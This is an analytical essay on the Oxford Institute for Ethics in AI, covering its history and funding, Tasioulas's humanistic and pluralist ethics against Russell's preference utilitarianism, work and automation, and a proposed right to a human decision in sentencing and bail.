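# The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI: its humanistic ethics and how it seeks influence

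## What the Institute is and what it means by ethics

The Institute for Ethics in AI is a research institute at the University of Oxford that studies the ethical questions artificial intelligence (AI) raises. It is part of the Faculty of Philosophy, which is unusual for a body that deals with technology. Its place there reflects the view that decisions about AI depend on what makes a human life go well and on what people owe one another. On this view, neither better engineering nor checking what the law allows can settle such questions, so philosophy and the wider humanities have to take part. The Institute's first director, John Tasioulas, who works on ethics and the philosophy of law, set out this reasoning under the name "humanistic ethics".

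### Founding, money and directors

The money came from Stephen Schwarzman, chairman, chief executive and co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone. In June 2019 Oxford announced that he was giving it £150 million, its largest single donation since the Renaissance according to the university's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities*. Oxford reported another £25 million in March 2022, when the city council approved the plans for a new building, and by September 2025 the university's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford* (2025) put the total at £185 million.

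This money supports more than the Institute. The Schwarzman Centre also houses seven humanities faculties, a library, the Oxford Internet Institute, a 500-seat concert hall, a theatre and a cinema. It opened to academics on 13 October 2025, and the Institute for Ethics in AI moved in that year.

By then the Institute had been at work for five years. Oxford announced its first team, seven philosophers including two doctoral students, in 2020. The Institute formally launched on 16 February 2021 with an online panel about AI and democracy. In *Interview with John Tasioulas*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), Tasioulas stressed that members hold established university posts and do not depend on short-term grants. He said this lets them follow the problems that grip them and leads their colleagues in philosophy to treat them as peers.

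Tasioulas was director from October 2020 to September 2025. His successor is Edward Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher who works on the boundary between ethics and the philosophy of mind. The Institute's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director* describes him as interim director for a 12-month term, but its *Institute team* page now lists him simply as director.

### The mission, then and now

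The Institute today describes its mission as doing research across philosophy, law, social science and computer science, making that research accessible to the public, and connecting it with government, business and charities. Its *About the Institute* adds that its researchers want to "co-design" regulation with outside partners, and that they write apps and open-source code as well as papers. *Institute for Ethics in AI*, a Mapping the Arts and Humanities directory entry last updated in September 2026, lists six priority research areas: law, regulation and policy; health and care; creativity; the family and society; the relation between AI and humanity; and what the Institute calls "philosophy to code". The Institute's Human-Centered AI Lab works on the last of these, building software meant to put ideas such as agency and human flourishing into practice.

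Under Tasioulas the emphasis was more political. The University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI* named two foundations for the work: human rights, as the norms that protect human dignity, and democracy, as the form of government that best expresses those rights. An earlier version of the Institute's *Key themes* page began its list with democracy and ended it with the environment, but neither word appears in the six current headings. The current *About* page still lists human rights among the themes, but it mentions democracy only as the kind of society that needs independent advice about AI.

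Headings are weak evidence of what people research, and much democratic theory could fit under policy, law and regulation. The Institute has also had a technical side since the day it launched, when it appointed a computer scientist, Vincent Conitzer, as head of technical AI engagement. But the staff has shifted in the same direction as the headings. The group began as seven philosophers and now includes a professor of law and a sociologist of the family, and its eight graduate scholars include as many computer scientists as philosophers.

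One of the Institute's newer priorities is a question that Tasioulas had wanted to set aside. On its *AI and humanity* page, the Institute asks what is unique to human beings, and whether AI should share the human world "as tools, or as peers". In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) thought it highly speculative to find a place for the dignity of intelligent machines. He wrote mainly about narrow AI, which performs limited tasks that take intelligence when a human does them, such as recognising faces or diagnosing disease. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match human intellectual abilities across the board, and he seriously doubted that it would arrive within any foreseeable period. This division between narrow AI and AGI is now dated. Whatever one decides about AGI, "narrow" is a poor word for the leading models of 2026, which write software, hold conversations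 and tutor schoolchildren.

### Two questions

For Tasioulas, ethics is first of all a part of ordinary thinking, which everyone does whether or not they have read any philosophy. It revolves around two questions: what it is to live a good or flourishing life, and what we owe to others. The first concerns a person's own well-being, and the second concerns morality, which covers our obligations and the rights that others hold against us. "Others" includes nonhuman animals and perhaps inanimate nature.

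Tasioulas needs both ideas because something can improve a person's life without fulfilling what others owe her. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture at Windsor Castle, Tasioulas (2023) mentions in passing someone deciding whether to buy a social robot to keep an elderly mother company. The robot might improve the mother's life if she is lonely and likes it. But her child might also owe her visits, and the robot would not fulfil that obligation even if it cheered her up.

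Tasioulas thinks it follows that nobody who makes decisions about AI can opt out of ethics. People build and deploy these systems to get something they consider worth having, such as knowledge, health, security or control. A company that says it leaves ethics to others has already answered both questions without noticing.

The Institute's current public explainer defines ethics as "the study of the good", together with the question of how to act well given what is good. This makes ethics a study, whereas Tasioulas had described it as a common activity, and it no longer treats what we owe to others as a separate question. Justice appears in a list of goods, alongside welfare, knowledge, autonomy and human connectedness. Philosophers disagree about whether obligations derive from goods or stand independently of them, and the short explainer takes no position on this. The list still reflects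 the view that there are many values rather than one, which matters a great deal to Tasioulas.

### Three ways of shrinking the subject

If ethics is this broad, much of what is called AI ethics covers only part of it. In the 2022 essay, Tasioulas describes three ways people narrow the subject.

They reduce it to fairness, meaning how some people fare compared with others. The familiar examples are facial recognition that disadvantages darker-skinned people, and software that screens job applications and marks women down because it was trained on the records of sexist employers. Tasioulas considers these problems vitally important. But if engineers removed the bias entirely, so that the software recognised every face equally well, a fairness audit would find nothing wrong, and the question of whether anyone should be scanning those faces at all, given people's rights to privacy, would remain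 unanswered. Ranking any job applicant by machine may also be disrespectful, and a comparison between groups would not reveal a wrong done to everyone equally.

They also reduce ethics to personal conduct, as if it had no bearing on institutions. Tasioulas says this is "arguably" true of effective altruism, a movement popular with wealthy people in technology that encourages individuals to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He considers it depoliticised and, in its effect, conservative. He contrasts this approach with that of Plato, who tried in the *Republic* to understand justice in a single soul by looking at it "writ large" in a city. In the case of the care robot, a purely personal ethics would cover the daughter's or son's decision about the purchase but not how a society should look after its old people.

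They also reduce ethics to norms that no court enforces, backed only by conscience and public opinion. Tasioulas told his Windsor audience that he often meets suspicion when he lectures, because listeners assume that anyone who talks about AI ethics wants technology companies to regulate themselves. He blames the companies for the confusion. They published codes of abstract principles and hired in-house ethicists, in part to ward off stricter rules, and critics who now dismiss ethics as toothless have adopted the industry's definition of it. He answers that a legal ban on facial recognition, or on systems that manipulate people or rank them socially, rests on judgments about what makes life worth living and what we owe to others, just as a private decision does. One old tradition goes further and identifies justice with the moral rights that the law should in principle enforce.

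This is the background to his exchange with Kate Crawford, the author of *Atlas of AI* and a founder of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Crawford advised people to "focus less on ethics and more on power", since AI systems tend to strengthen whoever deploys them. Tasioulas questions how anyone could act on that advice without ethics. A person with no ethical views could describe who holds power over whom but could not object to it. Crawford herself wants to examine powerful institutions in the light of equality, justice and democracy. Equality and justice are ethical values, and democracy needs ethical values to explain and defend it.

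This argument is hard to fault logically, but I doubt that it fully answers Crawford's worry, which can be read as tactical advice that critics may do better with another word if companies have captured "ethics". Tasioulas partly accepts the premise, because he too thinks that large technology firms shaped the field to protect their commercial ambitions. They still disagree about whether to reclaim the word or abandon it. The Institute has a particular reason to take the point about power seriously, because it received a financier's gift. It has since used both vocabularies on its home page, where it advertises a course for executives by saying that the hardest decisions about AI concern "power, values and responsibility".

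### Why obeying the law is not enough

In the interview that Pickles (2020) published as *John Tasioulas on Ethics in AI*, Tasioulas gave two reasons why ethics is more fundamental than law. First, we can always ask whether an existing law is acceptable, and we cannot answer by citing the law again. Second, people need more than legal rules to live good lives. An employer who ranks applicants by machine may comply with every statute in force even if the statutes are bad or the practice fails to treat applicants with respect.

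He drew a parallel with the pandemic, then in its first year. Governments said they were following the science, but science could only predict the effects of their choices. Deciding how much prosperity to give up for how much health, and who should bear the risk, required value judgments. A compliance officer's role is limited in a similar way to an epidemiologist's, since it involves judging whether a product meets the rules, not whether the rules are the right ones.

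Tasioulas says repeatedly that citizens and legislators should decide on regulation, and that experts, including philosophers, can at most improve the quality of the argument. But he complained that a House of Lords report on AI had involved no philosopher, although philosophers had played an active part in earlier government reports on censorship, gambling and in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

Ethics is difficult to use as a basis for law because people disagree about it, while a law must give everyone the same public answer, including those who think it mistaken. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, concluded that because reasonable people disagree so widely about ethical truth, a state should not rely on beliefs about it to justify what it does. Tasioulas replies that the respect we owe to people who disagree with us is itself an ethical matter, so appealing to that respect does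 not avoid ethics. That seems right, but a follower of Rawls could accept it and still deny that a government may restrict some use of AI on the basis of one contested view of the good life. Tasioulas's essay sets this controversy aside, and anyone who wants humanistic ethics to guide legislation will eventually have to address it.

### Medicine as model and warning

Oxford has justified the Institute from the beginning by comparison with medical ethics. The 2019 announcement said that the humanities had helped to guide that debate thirty years before. On its current *About* page, the Institute says that philosophers made a major contribution forty years ago, and that it hopes to make a similar one to AI.

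Tasioulas shares the hope but worries about ethics losing touch with philosophy. The people he admires in medical ethics, among them Onora O'Neill, Jonathan Glover, Tom Beauchamp and Mary Warnock, worked on it as part of a much wider philosophical agenda. He told the Blog of the APA that when the field loses that connection, it becomes intellectually thin and turns into a bureaucratic routine of sitting on committees, a point he credited to his colleague Julian Savulescu. He already saw signs of this in AI ethics in 2020, when he told Pickles that too much of it recycled the language of corporate governance or consisted of soundbites and buzzwords.

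AI also presents a problem that medicine did not, because it is used in courts, armies, offices and the arts. Tasioulas thinks it hopeless for anyone to claim ethical expertise in all of them. He proposes that scholars combine serious training in one discipline with real knowledge of a particular field and the values that matter most there.

The committees that Tasioulas finds so dull are also one way medical ethics reaches hospitals and laboratories, since a researcher who needs a committee's approval has to listen to it. Some of the thinness may be necessary for medical ethics to have that influence. An AI ethics as deep as he wants would still need something like these committees, and it is not obvious that it would stay as deep once it had them.

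### The rival view

By the time of the Windsor lecture, Tasioulas grouped the dangers differently. Besides the narrowing of ethics, he now spoke of its hollowing out, in which people still ask both of the big questions but give answers that are too simple. His main example is utilitarianism, and in the 2022 essay specifically preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that most fulfils people's preferences, added up across everyone affected. On this view, a person flourishes to the extent that they get what they prefer, and we owe it to others to make the total fulfilment of preferences as large as possible.

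## Flourishing and plural values against the maximising of preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) about how people can keep control of machines more capable than they are. Tasioulas reads Russell as taking preference utilitarianism for granted, so that deciding what to do means predicting the results of each option and picking the one with the highest score.

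Computers are good at that kind of work. In their 2024 white paper *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Tasioulas and the historian of ancient Greece Josiah Ober suggest that this partly explains why the view attracts people who build AI. The view looks scientific, counts everyone equally, and leaves little room for an official's biased judgement.

Tasioulas objects both to adding up preferences and to treating them as the measure of a good life. Suppose a crowd of Romans wants to watch lions eat a few Christians. The Christians want very badly to live, but if preferences are added up, those of a large enough crowd outweigh theirs. A right is supposed to prevent this by limiting what anyone may do to a person, however much others would gain.

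Many preferences are racist or sexist, and others rest on false or incomplete information. Some people have learned to want little because oppression left them little to hope for. We can ask of any preference whether we ought to have it, and Tasioulas concludes that preferences cannot ultimately determine what is valuable. He considers these objections fatal, though he acknowledges that some philosophers defend revised versions of the theory.

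### What Russell proposes

Russell offers three principles for designing machines. The machine's only aim is to fulfil human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people do. By preferences he means everything you might care about, not just consumer tastes. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, you could express a preference in this sense by saying which life you would rather have, or that you are indifferent.

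The uncertainty is there for safety. Suppose a household robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that an action would be worth 10 points to its owner, and a 40 per cent chance that it would leave her 10 points worse off. If the robot goes ahead, she gains 2 points on average. If it asks first, and she stops it whenever the action would harm her, the average rises to 6. A robot that was certain of her preferences would have no such reason to ask. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022), an essay in the same issue of the journal *Daedalus* as Tasioulas's, gives the general result that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences never has an incentive to stop that person switching it off.

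Russell denies that he is trying to give machines ethics. His machines would predict people's preferences without adopting them, so a robot in a vegetarian household would not cook meat there but could cook it for the neighbours. Ethical questions still arise when an action affects two people who want different things. For these cases Russell turns to utilitarianism, and his starting proposal is to weigh everyone's preferences equally and maximise the sum. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists how to weigh several people's interests among the open problems.

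Tasioulas is therefore right about the framework but unfair about how Russell holds it. He writes that the book hardly registers how contestable the theory is, and the white paper calls Russell's assumption uncritical. In fact, Russell spends several pages on challenges to utilitarianism. One is Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a person who enjoys everything so intensely that maximising total satisfaction would mean giving him everyone else's resources. But the debates Russell considers most important for designers are about how to calculate that total, including how to compare one person's satisfaction with another's and how to compare populations of different sizes, whereas Tasioulas doubts that we should be maximising a total at all.

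### How far this answers the charges

Russell responds to the example of the Roman crowd by ignoring preferences for other people's suffering. He follows John Harsanyi, the economist whose preference utilitarianism he adopts. Harsanyi argued that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt a third. This excludes the sadists' preferences. But a spectator might only like lions and excitement, and be just as happy if the victims felt nothing. His preference still counts, and the preferences of enough spectators like him would outweigh those of the Christians.

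The same difficulty arises where nobody wishes anyone harm. A surgeon could save five patients by taking a healthy person's organs without permission. Russell replies that such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so no utilitarian would consider it. That is a good argument against a policy people know about, but a weaker one against a single killing that nobody discovers. It also makes the victim's protection depend on how other people would feel. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes a firmer claim from Russell, that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life trumps it "every time". If he means this to hold however many people share the belief, he has accepted a right that no sum of preferences can override.

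Russell deals much better with ignorance. People can be wrong about what they would like. His example is the durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others compare to sewage. Someone who has always avoided it may turn out to love it. Russell defines preferences by the choice between the two films, rather than by what people choose today. On his definition, a mistaken choice is only misleading evidence of what a person prefers, so the objection that preferences are ill-informed works against cruder theories than his.

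Some prejudices would also disappear with better information, and Harsanyi's rule excludes the wish to see a despised group suffer. Envy and pride are harder to deal with. Russell notes that they work mathematically much like sadism, since an envious person gains when a neighbour loses, but he is reluctant to ignore them because people's self-esteem may depend on them. Somebody has to decide which preferences to leave out, and a record of people's preferences cannot settle that ethical question.

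His proposal has least to offer people who have adapted to oppression. A woman brought up to think that education is not for her might choose the film without it, even if she is not misinformed about anything in either film. A machine that starts out uncertain about her wishes will learn them accurately and then help her to live without schooling. Its initial uncertainty does not help her, because the problem is the preference itself. Russell acknowledges in *If We Succeed* that culture and propaganda mould people's preferences so that they comply with existing power, and he lists changing preferences among the questions still to solve.

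### Many values, and no master value

Tasioulas proposes value pluralism instead of a single measure. This is the view that there are several basic values, none of which reduces to the others or to a master value. He lists achievement, understanding, friendship and play among the things that make a life go well. Morality includes justice, fairness, charity and the common good.

Besides utilitarianism, this rules out views that reject the maximising of preferences but still use one concept to cover everything. Tasioulas argues that human rights cannot cover everything, because AI damages the environment in ways that matter apart from their effect on people, and because nobody has a right to some important values. A convicted criminal, for example, has no right to mercy, but a judge who never showed any would fall short as a judge. Trustworthiness cannot cover everything either, because before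 we can call a hiring system trustworthy, we have to know what we are trusting it to do, such as treat applicants fairly or protect their privacy. Fairness and privacy are then the more basic values, and trustworthiness consists in reliably respecting them.

This seems to conflict with the Institute's description of its work under Tasioulas, which named human rights and democracy as its two foundations. The description contradicts the essay if a foundation is something from which everything else is supposed to follow. Ober and Tasioulas offer a way to reconcile them. They ground human rights in universal human interests, which are elements of a flourishing life, so on their account rights depend on something more basic. They add that virtue requires more than respecting rights, since a tolerant person puts up with eccentricities that others have no right to make her accept. Human rights and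 democracy can then be minimum conditions for a decent political community, which is consistent with the essay, although "foundations" is a misleading word for such conditions.

### Teaching or surgery

If there are many values, they will sometimes conflict, and Tasioulas thinks that often no option is then best overall. In his example, some careers may be better for a person than others, but there may be no single best one, only a few that are no worse than the rest. He calls this incommensurability, meaning that neither of two options is better and they are not exactly equal.

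It is natural to suspect that two such options are simply tied. Philosophers reply with what they call the small-improvement argument. Tasioulas does not use it in the essay, but it works well with the two careers he mentions, teaching and surgery. Suppose that for a particular person all of the following are true:

1. Neither teaching nor surgery is the better career.
2. Teaching with an extra £500 a year is better than teaching without it.
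3. Teaching with the extra £500 is still not better than surgery.

If the two careers were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. The £500 bonus does not do this, so the careers are not equal. A single numerical score, with higher numbers for better options, also cannot represent this person's ranking. Teaching and surgery would need the same number, because neither is better. Teaching with the bonus would need a higher number than plain teaching, and so a higher number than surgery, but that would make it better than surgery, which contradicts the third statement.

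The weak point is how anyone knows that the first and third statements are true. One career may really be better for this person even though they cannot tell which, and then a small bonus would not settle their doubts either. Russell explains a very similar case this way. He imagines a school leaver who cannot choose between becoming a librarian and a coal miner, and attributes her hesitation to uncertainty about her own tastes, how each career would turn out and the future of the local mine. He thinks that in many cases a clear preference would emerge long before the end of the two films. His definition of a preference allows her only to prefer one life or to be indifferent. A pluralist thinks she might watch both films to the end, understand everything in them and still find neither life better. The small-improvement argument cannot settle this disagreement alone, because it assumes that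 the hesitation is more than ignorance.

An engineer could accept the argument and still build the machine, because a machine can work with a partial ranking, one that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Suppose teaching scores 8 for free time and 4 for technical skill, surgery scores 4 and 8, and reasonable people may give free time anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent of the weight. At 40 per cent surgery wins by 6.4 to 5.6, and at 60 per cent teaching wins by the same margin. The programmer can tell the machine to rank one option above another only if it wins at every permitted weight. A bonus worth 0.1 then makes teaching better than it was without making it better than surgery, as in the argument. The machine discards teaching without the bonus, along with any other career that loses to another at every permitted weight, and returns surgery and teaching with the bonus.

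This reply considerably weakens the objection. Incommensurability is an argument against using a single score, including a total of everyone's preferences, but not against computation itself. Tasioulas partly concedes this when he says that algorithms will have to become more sophisticated to balance several values. Somebody must still decide which values to include and which weights are reasonable, and somebody must then choose from the list. If the machine uses a hidden rule to break the deadlock, that rule settles a choice that the reasons left open.

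The point also affects how we judge human decisions. In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein complain that judges and employers vary too much in how they treat similar cases. Tasioulas replies that the book treats bail decisions as predictions of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. A judge may also care about the gravity of the charge or about children who depend on the accused. Two judges who weigh these things differently may both be reasonable, so some of the variation is not error. Some of it surely is error, and the argument does not show how much.

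### An early attempt to model plural values

Tasioulas also co-wrote *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a machine can handle many values. The team started from 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi, an earlier demonstration of machine moral judgement. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bore on each situation and mark whether each supported or opposed the action. They then trained their own model, Kaleido, on the resulting entries, about 218,000 in all. Given a lie told to protect a friend's feelings, for example, Kaleido should list honesty against the lie and the friend's well-being in favour of it.

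Three crowdworkers checked each of a tenth of the entries, and all three approved 91 per cent of them. They suggested a missing value in only 0.35 per cent of cases, though it is hard to notice what a list has left out. People preferred the lists from the largest version of Kaleido to GPT-4's 58 per cent of the time, but Kaleido's lists were slightly longer, and people tend to prefer longer ones. Kaleido's scores for how relevant a value was correlated only weakly with human opinion, at between 0.25 and 0.31.

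So in 2023 a machine could already list considerations that most people found sensible. It is less clear that the project stayed pluralist in how it used the list. To reach a verdict on an action, Sorensen and colleagues multiplied each value's relevance by how far it supported or opposed the action, then added up the results. If the small-improvement argument is right, reducing many values to one number in this way cannot work in general. The researchers presented this as an extension and not as the main purpose, and they pointed out that users can see what each value contributes and switch any of them off. Another of their experiments suits pluralism better. When the system's verdict was finely balanced, people were more likely to find the case ambiguous or controversial, so the system could flag a conflict without settling it.

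The comparison with GPT-4 is now dated. A stronger model would presumably write better lists, but the designer would still decide whether to add the values up.

### What flourishing is

Pluralism is the view that many things are good for people, but it doesn't explain why these things and not others. Ober and Tasioulas look for the explanation in human nature. Following Aristotle, they describe human beings as social animals who reason and communicate through language. People flourish by using these capacities freely and well over a whole life, in activities worth doing. Virtues such as courage and justice are part of flourishing, so acting morally and living well overlap much more than modern readers tend to assume.

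On this account, flourishing is something a person does. If a government put a happiness drug in the water supply, people would feel satisfied without having done anything, and Tasioulas thinks their lives would lack what matters most. Russell similarly imagines Harriet, who wants to climb Everest, and points out that a robot that carried her to the summit would deprive her of the challenge. On his theory, activity can therefore have value for anyone who wants it. The Aristotelian goes further and says that even someone content with the drug is missing something.

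Ober and Tasioulas take up several objections. One draws on David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be, so facts about human nature would seem to prove nothing about how to live. They answer that their idea of human nature already includes judgements about what it is for a human life to go well, and that it draws on history, art and literature as well as biology. This avoids deriving values from facts alone, but anyone who doubts that reasoning matters more than comfort will also doubt their description of human nature, so they cannot use it as neutral evidence. They also deny that they need the belief that nature has purposes, which modern science has abandoned. That seems fair, since someone can hold that friendship is good for human beings without thinking that nature designed them for it.

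Aristotle's own record is more troubling, because he thought that some people were slaves by nature and that women could not deliberate properly about politics. Ober and Tasioulas call these views grotesquely mistaken, and say that any account of human nature is provisional and open to correction by people from other times and places. That is the right response, but the danger remains, because Aristotle was also confident that he was describing human nature. An account centred on reason and language must also explain how people with severe cognitive disabilities flourish.

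Another objection, a political one, is Rawls's view that the state should not take sides about the good life. The 2022 essay set that view aside, and the white paper takes sides by saying that a political community exists to help its members flourish. Ober and Tasioulas try to keep this liberal by arguing that virtue requires free choice, so a state cannot force anyone to be virtuous. That limits coercion, but it leaves open how far a government may use taxes, schools and subsidies to favour some ways of living, such as having a job.

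### Work, basic income and automation

Some technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, have favoured a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as the answer if AI takes most jobs. Ober and Tasioulas doubt that automation will produce enough wealth to pay for it. Their main objection, which would stand even if it did, is that a basic income replaces the wage but not the other goods a job can provide. One is achievement, which they define as using one's powers to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end. Others are friendship with colleagues, the self-respect of contributing to society as an equal, and knowledge of the world gained by struggling with it.

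They consider the philosopher John Danaher's suggestion that games could fill the gap, since games are also difficult. They reply that the aim of a game is usually trivial. Getting a ball into a hole doesn't matter outside the game, while a nurse's patient really needs to get better. Workers who kick a football about at lunchtime are also mostly after fun, not achievement. This argument is persuasive about games like golf, but it doesn't address caring for a parent, bringing up children or running a youth club. These are demanding, sociable and plainly worthwhile, and a basic income would give people more time for them. Tasioulas allowed for this in 2022, when he wrote that the answer partly depends on whether other activities could feasibly replace the fulfilment of work, soon and for most of those who lose their jobs. Philosophy cannot settle that in advance, because it depends on how people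 would actually live.

Ober and Tasioulas accept that much work has been dull, exhausting and degrading. They think we should be happy to hand dangerous or demeaning tasks to machines, and may even be obliged to. In good jobs, however, they want AI to help people do the work better, and they warn against what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call "so-so automation", which replaces workers while producing hardly any more. They also doubt that a job is only a list of tasks. A well-known Oxford study, which put 47 per cent of American occupations at risk, counted school bus drivers among them. A critic pointed out that few parents would leave twenty children in a driverless vehicle with no adult.

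The hardest case is a good job that a machine does much better. If robots operated more safely than surgeons, replacing the surgeons would deprive them of an achievement but give their patients more years of life. Pluralism doesn't require putting the surgeons' achievement first, and doing so here would be hard to defend. With teaching or carpentry, where the gain in results might be small, a society could reasonably decide either way. Ober and Tasioulas want workers to have more say in such decisions, citing Germany, where workers are represented on company supervisory boards. That would protect the surgeons' interest in their work, but patients would need a say too.

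## Human decisions, democracy and dignity

A patient who chooses a robot over a human surgeon wants to survive the operation and has little reason to care who performs it. Tasioulas takes much the same view of cancer diagnosis. If a machine detects tumours more accurately than a doctor, it hardly matters that no human judgement was involved. Criminal sentencing seems different to him. A robot judge might be less biased and more consistent than a human one, but the defendant would still have lost something. Tasioulas concludes that how we reach a decision matters as well as how it turns out.

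The contrast between medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing is plausible because whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on who looks for it, while a sentence is something a community does to one of its members. Who imposes the sentence, and for what reasons, is therefore part of what happens to that person. But medicine involves more than diagnosis, and telling a patient that she is dying may call for a human being even if finding the tumour did not.

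### What a defendant would lose

When an AI decides a case, one loss is the right kind of explanation. Ober and Tasioulas say that a defendant should get reasons that both justify the decision and caused it. They mention Lex Machina, which predicts the outcome of patent cases about as well as top patent lawyers do, using facts such as the sum claimed and the names of the judge and the litigants. Its predictions may often be right, but nobody should win a case because of the judge's name. Language models can now write a judgment in plain English, but it is harder to know whether the reasons in it produced the verdict. Human judges also sometimes decide first and find reasons afterwards, so this argument favours them only as far as they are better than AI at giving reasons that meet both conditions.

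Accountability is harder to replace. A judge chooses how to apply the law to a particular person and has to answer for that choice. The officials who bought a sentencing system would have to answer for buying it, but that isn't the same as answering for this prisoner's six-year sentence. A court could require a named official to sign every sentence, but the signature would mean little if the official hadn't thought about the case.

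The remaining ground is reciprocity among citizens, which Ober and Tasioulas develop as solidarity. In their example of mercy, a judge who reduces a sentence because the offender had an abusive childhood may be thinking that she could have ended up in the same place. A machine could produce the same reduction, but not for that reason, because it has had no childhood. Even a conscious and rational machine would not share the human condition, so this ground doesn't depend on the limits of today's technology.

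But many judges share very little with the people they sentence, and a prisoner might prefer a year less in jail to a judge's fellow-feeling. Tasioulas could reply that other citizens also have a stake, because judges punish in their name. That is reasonable, but some prisoners would then serve longer for the sake of a relationship they may not value.

Tasioulas also argues that when options are incommensurable and none is best, people develop their characters by choosing for themselves. This argument works for someone choosing a career but is much less convincing for judges, because a defendant shouldn't have to bear the consequences of a judge's self-expression. Tasioulas accepts that we must balance this kind of autonomy against treating like cases alike, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call for in *Noise*.

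### What human judges may cost

Bail is a good test case because it falls between diagnosis and sentencing. The judge predicts what a defendant will do if released, much as a doctor predicts the course of a disease, but the decision can jail someone who may be innocent.

The best-known evidence for algorithms comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They trained a program on records of New York City arrests to predict which defendants would misbehave before trial. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if free, so the researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose later conduct they know, and let the program jail the ten it rates riskiest. They then compare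 the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

In their simulations, which counted missed court dates as crime, the program cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) suggested that judges treated irrelevant details as informative.

Tasioulas responded to *Noise* by arguing that judges may reasonably weigh other things, such as a defendant's children. But American bail law often requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and where it does, a judge who weighs the children is departing from the law, however humane the motive. Pluralism can excuse judges for having different priorities, and later work also allows for some difference in values. Even so, the economist Ashesh Rambachan examined 758,027 New York decisions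 and found at least 32 per cent of judges inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Roughly, those judges did not consistently choose what would do best even by their own weighing of crime against detention, which pluralism does not excuse.

Evidence from real courtrooms is less favourable to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial that randomised whether a judge saw a defendant's risk score. The scores did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score alone, or with a language model, would have made them worse. The language model is at least two years old, so that comparison is weak evidence about current ones. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a similar randomised trial in Utah of the same scoring tool, the Public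 Safety Assessment, and also tries to improve the tool.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider literature and found mixed results in studies comparing algorithms with judges, and at most modest effects when judges received algorithmic advice. They cite a review of six pretrial tools with accuracy scores (AUC) between 0.64 and 0.73. A score of 0.7 means that, given one defendant who misbehaved and one who didn't, the tool rates the one who misbehaved as riskier 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

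These results don't refute Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated a more complex program that made the decisions itself. Most tools in use are simple points systems, and judges often override them. So human judges probably do only slightly worse than the tools courts have now, but they could do much worse than a good program. By the most optimistic estimate, a city that jails 10,000 people before trial could use such a program to safely release about 4,000 of them.

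Delay also harms litigants. Ober and Tasioulas report court backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. For some litigants in those cases, the realistic alternative to a machine's decision is to wait years for any decision.

### A right to a human decision

Ober and Tasioulas propose a new human right to a human decision. It would cover decisions that significantly affect people's rights, duties or basic interests, including hiring, sentencing, loans, welfare benefits, university places and priority for medical treatment. For some of these, the right would forbid AI from deciding. For others, AI could decide, but people could opt out beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards.

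They leave it to democratic publics to decide which decisions belong in which group, and the answers may reasonably differ from country to country. But their arguments suggest an order. Sentencing is the strongest candidate for a ban, because accountability and solidarity matter most when the state punishes someone. An appeal seems enough for a routine benefits claim, where a fast answer may matter more to the claimant than who gives it. An opt-out suits hiring if an applicant objects to having a machine rank her at all, but it protects her only if employers don't penalise applicants who use it.

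Parts of this right already exist in law. In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and one of the first fellows in the Institute's Accelerator Fellowship Programme, traces it to France in 1978. The main versions differ a good deal.

| Law | What it gives people | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 | A ban on relying only on automated profiling for certain decisions about human conduct | Applies only to those decisions |
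| EU General Data Protection Regulation, 2016 | A right not to be subject to a wholly automated decision with serious effects | Exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent |
| China's personal information law, 2021 | A right to an explanation and to reject a wholly automated decision | The decision must have a significant impact |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | A right to an explanation of the AI's role | Covers certain high-risk systems and gives no right to a human decision |
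| Italy's AI law, 2025 | Judges always keep responsibility for decisions when AI supports their work | Doesn't stop them using AI |

The proposed right is broader than these laws, since it would belong to every human being wherever they live. Its definition would also need to specify how much a person must contribute before a decision counts as human, because a clerk who approves a score every two seconds has technically decided each case.

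Shany argues that the right to a human decision is well on its way to becoming a human right in international law. New human rights usually gain acceptance through moral arguments, analysis of the problem they would solve, and broad political support. In 2023 he found the first two already in place and expected political support to follow as more countries passed similar laws. *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) adds that automated authority may offend human dignity even when the decision is sound. Shany also thinks existing laws fall short of a human right, partly because people can consent to give up their protection. But any right to opt out leaves people free not to use it, and the more serious worry is that someone who badly needs a loan will consent to almost anything.

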